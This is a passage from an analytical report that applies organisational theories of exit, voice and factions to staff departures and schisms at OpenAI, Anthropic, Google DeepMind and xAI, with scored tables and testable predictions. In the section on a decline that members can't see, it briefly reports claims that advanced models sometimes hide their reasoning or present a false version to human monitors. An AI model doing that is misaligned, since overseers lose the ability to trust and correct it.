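| Balanced camps | Whether each side holds votes, money or skills that the other needs | Deadlock and possible breakup | Pache and Santos |
| Hiring from several communities | Where staff trained and worked before | More camps | Battilana and Dorado |
| Belief that overlaps with team and friendship | Shared papers, offices, homes and earlier jobs | More danger of schism | Lau and Murnighan |
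| Easy outside money | What investors pay for teams without a product | More danger of schism | Klepper and Thompson |
| Unvested pay | Vesting terms and limits on selling shares | Fewer exits of any kind | Van Maanen and Barley |
| Working channels for dissent | Whether objectors get answers and keep their jobs | More voice, fewer exits | Hirschman |
| Fast growth in headcount | Staff numbers over time | More camps | Zilber |
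| Concentrated control | Who can outvote everybody else | Less deadlock | Pache and Santos |

Some lab traits make people quarrel, some make them leave, and only a few make them leave together. A lab can therefore have most of these traits and lose its best people one at a time, without a schism.

### Opposite predictions

If a lab's leaders remove its safety team from the release process and move it to a separate building, Besharov and Smith would expect less conflict, because the team no longer has a say in releases. Lau and Murnighan's work on faultlines suggests a greater risk of schism, because people who share a belief now also share a manager and a workplace. Both could be right at different times. The team might stop arguing but become estranged, and a year later it could leave together if someone funded it. Whether it leaves probably depends largely on whether it can do its work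 elsewhere. OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI needed OpenAI's models and chips, and its members scattered after its leaders resigned in 2024.

Easy exit can also prevent a schism or encourage one. On Hirschman's account, it lets the most worried people leave before they can organize, while on Klepper and Thompson's account, it makes founding a rival easier. The outcome depends on what outsiders offer. Job offers go to individuals and disperse a faction, whereas an investor can fund a whole group. Suppose ten researchers at a lab want to found a rival and need six founders. If each has a 10 per cent chance of taking another job in any month, on average about 6.6 of them will remain after four months and 5.9 after five, so an investor has to fund them within about four months.

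Concentrated control prevents deadlock because somebody can always decide. But in Klepper and Thompson's model, the managers who leave are those with no influence over the decision. The table follows Pache and Santos, since a breakup needs two sides with power, though an owner who always wins may drive out most of the people who disagree.

Hiring from one community should prevent rival camps only while that community approves of the employer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, some prominent members of which have since turned against the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day the company went public, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. An employee with friends among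 the protesters has ties that conflict with her loyalty to the company, and Besharov and Smith thought such ties made an organization's logics less compatible.

Friendship is equally hard to classify as a predictor of schism or cohesion. The ties among Anthropic's seven founders helped them leave OpenAI together and have since helped keep Anthropic together. A close group makes a schism more likely unless it runs the lab, in which case it makes the lab more stable.

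### Five cases scored

In the next table, +1 means the public facts favour a split, −1 means they favour staying together, and 0 means they are mixed or missing. For example, divided control gets +1 and a lot of unvested pay gets −1.

Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026. At least four in five employees have therefore been there for less than two years. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Pay, however, favors cohesion. According to Weinberg, an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now, on average, have about $66 million once it vests.

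The main source on xAI is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and the institute rated the company's whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10.

| Trait | OpenAI 2020 | OpenAI 2023 | Anthropic 2026 | Google DeepMind 2026 | xAI 2026 |
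|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several logics at the core | +1, had begun to sell its research | +1, nonprofit board over a booming product | +1, safety and sales both affect releases | 0, products lead, with science alongside | −1, no meaningful safety team |
| Conflict over ends | 0, accounts differ | 0, both sides claimed the mission | 0, mostly over means, but over ends for some | +1, some staff object to military work itself | 0, no public dispute over aims |
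| Balanced camps | −1, the leavers were outranked | +1, board had the votes, staff had the skills | −1, founders can outvote the rest | −1, Google's executives decide | −1, Musk decides |
| Hiring from several communities | +1, safety researchers and start-up people | +1, safety researchers and new product staff | 0, early staff from one, later staff probably mixed | +1, two merged research groups | 0, one profession, several rival labs |
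| Belief overlaps with team and friendship | +1, siblings, housemates and co-authors | 0, safety staff shared teams, other ties unknown | −1, worry crosses teams and ranks | +1, London objectors share a site and a history | 0, no public evidence |
| Easy outside money | +1, sympathetic backers | +1, Microsoft offered everyone a job | +1, investors want AI teams | +1, investors want AI teams | +1, investors want AI teams |
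| Unvested pay | 0, the share plan was new | −1, a large share sale was pending | −1, large holdings still to vest | 0, vested shares sell at once | +1, takeover made holdings easier to sell |
| Working channels for dissent | +1, demands reportedly got no answer | +1, exit terms barred criticism | −1, open critics keep their jobs | 0, fair policy, but Google fired protesters | +1, very weak policy |
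| Fast growth in headcount | −1, still a small lab | +1, doubled in under a year | +1, more than fivefold in under two years | 0, no recent public count | 0, no recent public count |
| Concentrated control | +1, board could dismiss the chief executive | +1, board could dismiss the chief executive | −1, founders hold most votes | −1, Alphabet owns it | −1, Musk controls it |
| **Total** | **+4** | **+6** | **−2** | **+2** | **0** |
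| **What happened** | Schism | Mass threat to leave, then reunion | Has held together | Has held together | All 11 co-founders left, separately |

The totals match the outcome at only one extreme. Anthropic has the lowest score and has held together, but OpenAI in 2023 has the highest score and also held together. The one schism has the second-highest score. The 2023 revolt could be called a near-schism, which would count in the table's favour, or the strongest show of cohesion any lab has given, since 97 per cent of the staff signed one letter. I know of no rule, fixed before the event, for deciding between these readings, and the verdict on the table depends on which is right.

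Several rows of the table have little predictive value. Outside money was available in all five cases, so it can't explain why they ended differently. Balanced camps and concentrated control measure nearly the same thing, so the table counts a strong owner twice. The two OpenAI columns are also not independent cases, because the 2020 departures removed some of the most worried people from the lab before its 2023 crisis.

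### How easily the scores fit

Hindsight affects the first column most. The names of Anthropic's backers became public in 2021, Sutskever described the unanswered demands in 2025, and reporters looked into who had shared a house because the founders had become famous. Nobody has looked as carefully into who shares a house at Google DeepMind. A careful observer in November 2020 would probably have given all three items a 0, which would lower OpenAI's total for that year from +4 to +1, below Google DeepMind's. The reviewers also judged xAI's safety work in hindsight, in July 2026, after the company's founders had left.

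An analyst can also choose which traits to count, and almost any choice has a theory to justify it:

- Balanced camps alone put OpenAI in 2023 first.
- Conflict over ends alone puts Google DeepMind first.
- Unvested pay alone puts xAI first.
- Overlapping friendships and missing channels for dissent together put OpenAI in 2020 first, which is the "right" answer.

The ten traits can be chosen in 1,023 combinations, and 138 of these rank OpenAI in 2020 above the other four. A researcher who kept trying combinations would soon find one that did this, and could then write a persuasive article about why those traits matter.

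Meaningless traits would fit the schism nearly as well. If ten coin flips per lab replaced the ten traits, each coin would have a 1 in 16 chance of landing one way for the lab that split and the other way for the remaining four. The chance that at least one of the ten coins does this is about 48 per cent. If the analyst may also look for pairs, such as "a lab splits when it has both of these traits", on average between three and four of the 45 possible pairs will fit perfectly by luck.

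The choice of cases adds to the problem. Four of the five had a well-known crisis or breakaway, and the table leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and many smaller developers that never had a schism. If most of those companies also have mixed hiring, fast growth and several logics at the core, the traits are common to AI companies in general and don't predict which ones will split.

Adding more cases would help, but it would take a long time to collect enough. The five companies in this report have a combined 45 years or so of AI research, with one clear schism. A rough rule in medical statistics is to have ten events per predictor, so testing ten traits would require 100 schisms, or about 4,500 company-years at the same rate. Researchers would do better to study a more common event, such as three or more colleagues leaving for the same new employer within 90 days, and to score every lab on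 its traits each January, before anyone knows who will leave.

### Ratings of risk culture

Outside ratings avoid part of the hindsight problem because they have a fixed publication date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Three of its 65 criteria concern culture: whether leaders commit to managing risk, whether awareness of risk is part of daily work, and whether staff can speak up. On speaking up, Anthropic scored 90 per cent, xAI 75 and OpenAI 25. Anthropic's framework promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no contract terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

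The Future of Life Institute rated whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria drawn mostly from international standards. Anthropic got 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, and Meta 4.7. xAI got 1.0, although Stelling and colleagues had rated it well. They gave credit for a promise in xAI's framework, while the institute looked for the components of a working system, such as an independent investigator, and gave zero for anything it could not find.

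Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they took the documents at face value, and they note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report its own framework had promised. They also recorded whether a commitment was present without assessing its quality.

A company's policies can improve much faster than its managers' habits. In *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of AI companies, OpenAI said it had no set time for acknowledging or resolving a report. It adopted a new policy in January 2026, and by July it had full marks for both. In October it dismissed three safety researchers who had argued against its plans. Whoever was right about the dismissals, a whistleblowing policy probably wouldn't have covered the original dispute, because Balesni was arguing about how to design a model, not reporting misconduct. The ratings don't measure whether such an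 argument gets an answer.

Another of the institute's indicators comes closer to measuring culture. It covers known whistleblowing cases, gag clauses, what leaders say about internal critics, leaks, and departures linked to safety. Using it to predict departures is circular, because a lab that has just lost its safety staff will score badly for that reason. The indicator's standard of good practice is more useful. It is an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70 per cent agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Publishing the results every year would be more informative than all 29 points of policy.

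xAI offers one small test of whether safety ratings can forecast cohesion. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) ranked it fourth of eight companies, two places ahead of Meta. Eight of xAI's co-founders were still there at the time, and by the end of March all of them had left or stepped back. The company's ranking fell after these departures, to seventh of nine in the July edition. The institute was grading safety, not cohesion, so this is no criticism of its work.

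None of these ratings covers friendship, pay, or who would follow whom out of the door.

### Three predictions

A forecast that a given lab will have no schism next year is nearly useless, because at a rate of one schism per 45 company-years it would be right about 98 per cent of the time without any theory. The predictions below could more easily be wrong, and for each one a rival explanation implies a different outcome.

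If unvested pay has been holding Anthropic together, its longer-serving staff should start to leave as they become free to sell their shares. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question on the day of the listing. 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), a Bulgarian article that relays CNN, reports that turnover had been very low and that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares at once and the rest in stages. The prediction is that the departure rate among employees who joined before 2025 will be at least twice as high in the 12 months after the listing as in the 12 months before. If belief holds them instead, the rate should barely change. Public career profiles would give a rough estimate of the rate, and Anthropic's own records would give an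 exact figure. A large fall in the share price would make the result harder to interpret, because employees would have less reason to stay for their unvested shares.

The next prediction is that founders who share an objection to the lab they left are more likely to stay at the company they start. Anthropic's founders shared an objection to their old employer, and all seven are still at Anthropic. The founding team of Thinking Machines Lab made no such objection, and three of them went back to OpenAI within a year. A test would cover every AI company founded during 2027 by three or more people from one frontier lab. Someone who doesn't know how the companies turned out would sort them by whether the founders had, by launch day, publicly stated a shared objection to how that lab behaved. A year after launch, founders who had not stated one should be at least twice as likely to have left. The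 data would come from launch announcements and career profiles. With fewer than about five companies in each group, the result would mean little, whether or not it matched the prediction.

The last prediction tests channels for dissent. If the October dismissals convinced OpenAI's safety staff that objecting is dangerous, Hirschman would expect them to leave. By 1 October 2027, the share of OpenAI's safety researchers who have left, excluding the three it dismissed, should be at least one and a half times the share of its other researchers who have left, and the gap between the two groups should be wider than at Anthropic. Author lists on papers from the year before the dismissals would show who belonged to each group, and career profiles would show who had left. A failed prediction would be harder to interpret than a successful one, because frightened people may also stay and keep quiet,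 as Morrison and Milliken found. Only an anonymous staff survey could show whether a lab's safety researchers are content or have stopped speaking up.

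## Where the theories fit AI labs poorly

Researchers developed most of these theories by studying railways, churches, orchestras, banks and industrial laboratories. Several share assumptions that fit those organizations better than they fit a frontier lab.

### Camps that cross companies

Pache and Santos, like Kornhauser before them, look for rival camps inside a single organization, but AI staff who fear a catastrophe have allies at several companies. After Coxon resigned, researchers at rival labs used office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times.

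An analyst who counts only one lab's staff can therefore misjudge a faction's strength. Fifteen researchers who refuse a project have little leverage if the lab can hire replacements from its rivals, but much more if the rivals' researchers would refuse it too. Leaving a lab also doesn't necessarily mean leaving a faction. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. Hirschman would count this as an exit, but Coxon had only moved to the part of his camp that he thought more careful. He left the labs altogether after deciding that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a joint slowdown.

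Sociologists have theories about ties that cross company boundaries, but these are not the theories that explain factions. Van Maanen and Barley described occupational communities that extend beyond a single employer. AnnaLee Saxenian argued in 1994 that Silicon Valley's engineers were more committed to one another and to their technology than to any company. Nicole Raeburn's 2004 study of gay and lesbian employee networks in large American companies is an even closer parallel. The networks learned from one another across companies, but each had to win benefits from its own employer.

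Company boundaries still matter at the labs. In July 2026 Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. Within days, more than 1,100 employees of these and other rival companies had signed the petition on pacing AI development. Many staff agreed on pacing while their companies publicly disagreed about open models, a subject nobody asked the petitioners about.

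The theories need only a small change here. An analyst should measure a camp's size across the industry but its power within each company, because individual companies still decide whether to train or release a model.

### Executives who share the dissenters' fears

The classic account, in which managers represent commerce and professionals resist them, fits poorly with the response to Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all agreed with him. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies, according to Fortune (2026). Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board that same week. He is a safety researcher who does not think the industry, "including OpenAI", is on track to make the risk acceptable.

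Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their press statements and voice their fear in private. His account conflicts with the view that executives' warnings are marketing, which sceptics have often expressed (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*), because marketing would make executives sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness and has a stake in the matter, but Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down its dangers in its prospectus, which a company that wanted to market them would be unlikely to do.

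A better defence of the classic account is that an executive's position matters more than her beliefs, so outsiders should look at what the companies do. Under Anthropic's draft federal law, for example, an order to halt a model's training would have expired after 45 days, and the government would then have had to prove its whole case again, Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He found it unclear whether even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would have justified an order. METR's researchers were inside Anthropic when Amodei made his appeal, and they concluded that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

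Other decisions count against this defence, since both companies have accepted delays to their own disadvantage. A spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve its security. But several employees of frontier companies told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Shared fear evidently doesn't end the conflict, though it may shift the disagreement to whether a lab should slow down alone.

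Two people with the same fears can still disagree about whether to race. In an invented example, a chief executive and a researcher at the same lab both rate the outcome at 10 if their lab and its rival slow down, 4 if both race, 6 if only their lab races, and 0 if only the rival races. If the rival will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 4 + 2*p*, so slowing is better only if *p* is more than a half. The chief executive puts *p* at 0.4 and races, because racing is then worth 4.8 and slowing is worth 4. The researcher puts *p* at 0.6 and wants to slow down, because slowing is then worth 6 and racing is worth 5.2.

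Pache and Santos would call this a dispute over means, which they expected people to settle by compromise or a trial. But the only real trial is to slow down and see whether the rival does too, and if it doesn't, the lab can't easily recover its lead. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that organized staff could help a cautious chief executive. Companies struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside can enforce them, but if a rival's staff threatened to protest over a broken promise, *p* would rise.

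The classic division between managers and professionals is a poor guide to who will oppose whom at OpenAI or Anthropic. Asking each person what the lab should do if its rivals don't slow down would be more useful. The answers would probably put some executives and researchers on the same side, against other executives and researchers.

### A few powerful employees

Most research on dissent poorly describes the most sought-after AI researchers, because it treats the employee as the weaker party, who risks her job when she speaks. Curi writes that any deal a lab makes with the Trump administration, with another lab or internationally will also have to satisfy the lab's own top scientists. This frustrates officials in Washington, who see the companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another.

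The older assumption still fits most of the workforce. At Anthropic, the technical share of employees fell from 61 to 56 per cent in a year as sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Recruiters there have about as much power over company policy as recruiters anywhere else, and many of the technical staff are replaceable too. The October dismissals at OpenAI showed that a company can dismiss specialists if it accepts the publicity.

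However, scarcity doesn't explain Coxon's influence. Ghaffary describes him as a little-known rank-and-file employee, yet his posts on X drew more than 100 million views. He was influential because he had worked inside both companies and the public believed him.

The game that Clark, Golder and Golder built from Hirschman's ideas can account for public resignations with one more term. In the original, a company gives way to an employee who would otherwise leave only if *L*, the value to the company of her staying, is greater than 1. If a public resignation would also damage the company's reputation by *d*, the company gives way when *L* + *d* is greater than 1. It would not give way to a policy writer with an *L* of 0.2 who would leave quietly, but it would if it knew that she would resign publicly and that *d* was 0.9. The value of *d* probably falls with each similar resignation, as Robinson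 recognized.

The theories assume that employees have little power, which is true of some employees at AI labs but not all. An employee can have power because the lab can't replace her, because the public would listen to her, or because she holds votes, and few people have all three.

### Staff whom AI may replace

Hirschman and Kornhauser wrote about organizations that would always need the people they depended on, customers for Hirschman's railway and scientists for Kornhauser's firms. But AI labs are trying to build a product that can do their own researchers' work, and in 2026 they published figures on their progress.

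*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate from September, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude also wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code that month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The comparison in that title values Claude at the prices customers pay and leaves out employees' stock, which is a large part of what researchers earn.

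In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that by October the company's agents were completing 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded on only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing software for running models, and work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a long time to fix. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement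 may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

METR's review of Anthropic comes closest to an outside check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the company's acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made fully autonomous contributions.

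OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report. The question was hypothetical, and respondents were presumably thinking of their colleagues' jobs and not their own, but the answers suggest that many researchers already consider a large part of their team less valuable than the software.

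The best argument that staff will keep their power comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring theory". If a product fails whenever any one step fails, good work on each step is worth more when the other steps go well. Agents that do the routine steps well would then make the people who do the remaining steps more valuable. The theory fits reports from researchers on GPT-6 Astra, who credited people with all its core ideas, though some described developing ideas for its successor together with OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's technical workforce is also still growing, and OpenAI's recorded contributions to safety work rose by 77 per cent between January and September, partly because it hired more people.

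Those gains go mainly to experienced staff. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent. New recruits can bring a different institutional logic into an organization, so a lab that hires few of them may become more uniform in its views. Replacing researchers with agents also leaves fewer people who could object, resign or testify.

Staff can lose bargaining power well before they lose their jobs. Suppose 20 researchers complete 100 tasks a month, five each, and ten of them go on strike. Without agents, half the work stops. If agents let each remaining researcher do eight tasks a month, only a fifth stops. Labs publish how much agents do alongside their staff, but the strikers' power depends on how much work the lab could do without the strikers, and no lab has published that.

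This is the most serious of the five misfits, because the theories treat a member's value to the organization as fairly stable. An analyst can let *L* fall over time, which gives dissenters a reason to act early, but nobody knows how fast it will fall. One OpenAI researcher thought he still chose research ideas better than the models did, but had no confidence that this would last.

### A decline that members can't see

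In Hirschman's theory, members respond to a decline they notice. A customer of the Nigerian railway could see that her peanuts were late. By ordinary measures, frontier labs are improving: their models are more capable and their revenue is rising. The decline that dissenters see is in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Staff who work on the same models disagree about that chance. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. They also disagree about timing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, by some estimates, AI that can train its own more powerful successor could arrive as soon as the summer of 2027.

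Experience won't settle such a dispute soon. Suppose one researcher thinks each release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent. The probability of ten releases without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent on the first view and 99 per cent on the second. After ten such releases, a colleague who had thought both views equally likely should favour the lower estimate by only about 1.1 to 1.

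Secrecy hides much of the evidence that might help. The most worrying results come from models the public can't use, and Anthropic removed from METR's report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster, which gave the company a safety reason as well as a commercial one for withholding them. Even insiders can misjudge what they see. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write out a false version of it for human monitors.

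Hirschman did expect people who had given up a lot to join an organization to notice its decline late. His defenders can also point out that incidents make risk visible. Coxon told The New York Times that events such as the attack on Hugging Face had increased his concern, which built up gradually until "eventually it kind of snapped". Dissent did grow after that attack. But if staff respond to incidents rather than to the underlying risk, a lab that learned to prevent small accidents might face less dissent even as the danger of a large one grew.

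Hirschman's model still works if "decline" means a member's forecast rather than something she has observed. Exit and voice then depend on who has access to the evidence and whom she trusts to interpret it. Shared measurements would narrow the disagreement a little. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved over time, and has proposed using it to pace development. Staff at every lab could see from such figures how fast the models are improving, but not how dangerous they are.

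### Pay, status and personal quarrels

A sceptic could argue that all of these theories are unnecessary. On this view, people leave AI labs as they leave other employers, because they want more money or a better title, or dislike their boss, and they talk about principles afterwards because it sounds better.

The sceptic's view probably explains most departures. Suppose 200 people left Anthropic in 2026. The three whose protests became well known, Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh, would be 1.5 per cent of them. Even if ten others quietly left over a principle, the total would be 6.5 per cent. The return of three Thinking Machines Lab founders to OpenAI also fits the sceptic's view.

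The simple version of the view, that people leave over money or personal quarrels, poorly explains the protesters. Someone who leaves for money should wait for their shares to vest and take the best offer, but Coxon left before all his shares had vested, and Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Someone who leaves over a personal quarrel should blame a person, but Kalinowski praised Altman and objected to a decision. These people may be unusual because they chose to speak in public, but the theories of dissent are mainly about people like them.

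SignalFire's figures imply that about 18 per cent of OpenAI's recruits left each year. As a rough test, suppose each of the roughly 30 people who worked on the dangers of AGI had a 20 per cent chance of leaving and decided independently. About six would be expected to go, but Kokotajlo estimated that some 14 had gone by August 2024. The chance of losing 14 or more would have been about one in a thousand. Something was affecting the whole group, and individual pay offers don't explain it. It need not have been belief, because people also leave when a respected manager does, and Leike and Sutskever had resigned that May. But people who leave mainly out of attachment to a manager would be expected to follow him to his next job, and most of this group scattered.

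Research on ordinary staff turnover also covers resignations on principle. In 1994 Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell argued that people often quit after a jarring event, sometimes because it conflicts with their values. So the sceptic may not need institutional logics to explain why Coxon left. Turnover research is less helpful in explaining why senior colleagues who stayed endorsed what he said, or why staff at competing companies raised the same complaint within days. The theories of factions and voice better explain these group responses.

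Pay and belief can also affect the same departure, since belief may decide whether a researcher wants to leave and unvested shares may decide when she can afford to. Comparing several job offers made to the same person, as Stern did for biologists, could separate the two motives. If AI researchers with several offers regularly turned down the highest one for a lab they considered safer, money alone could not explain their choice. If they nearly always took the highest offer, the sceptic would be right about most of them, including some who later wrote about their principles.
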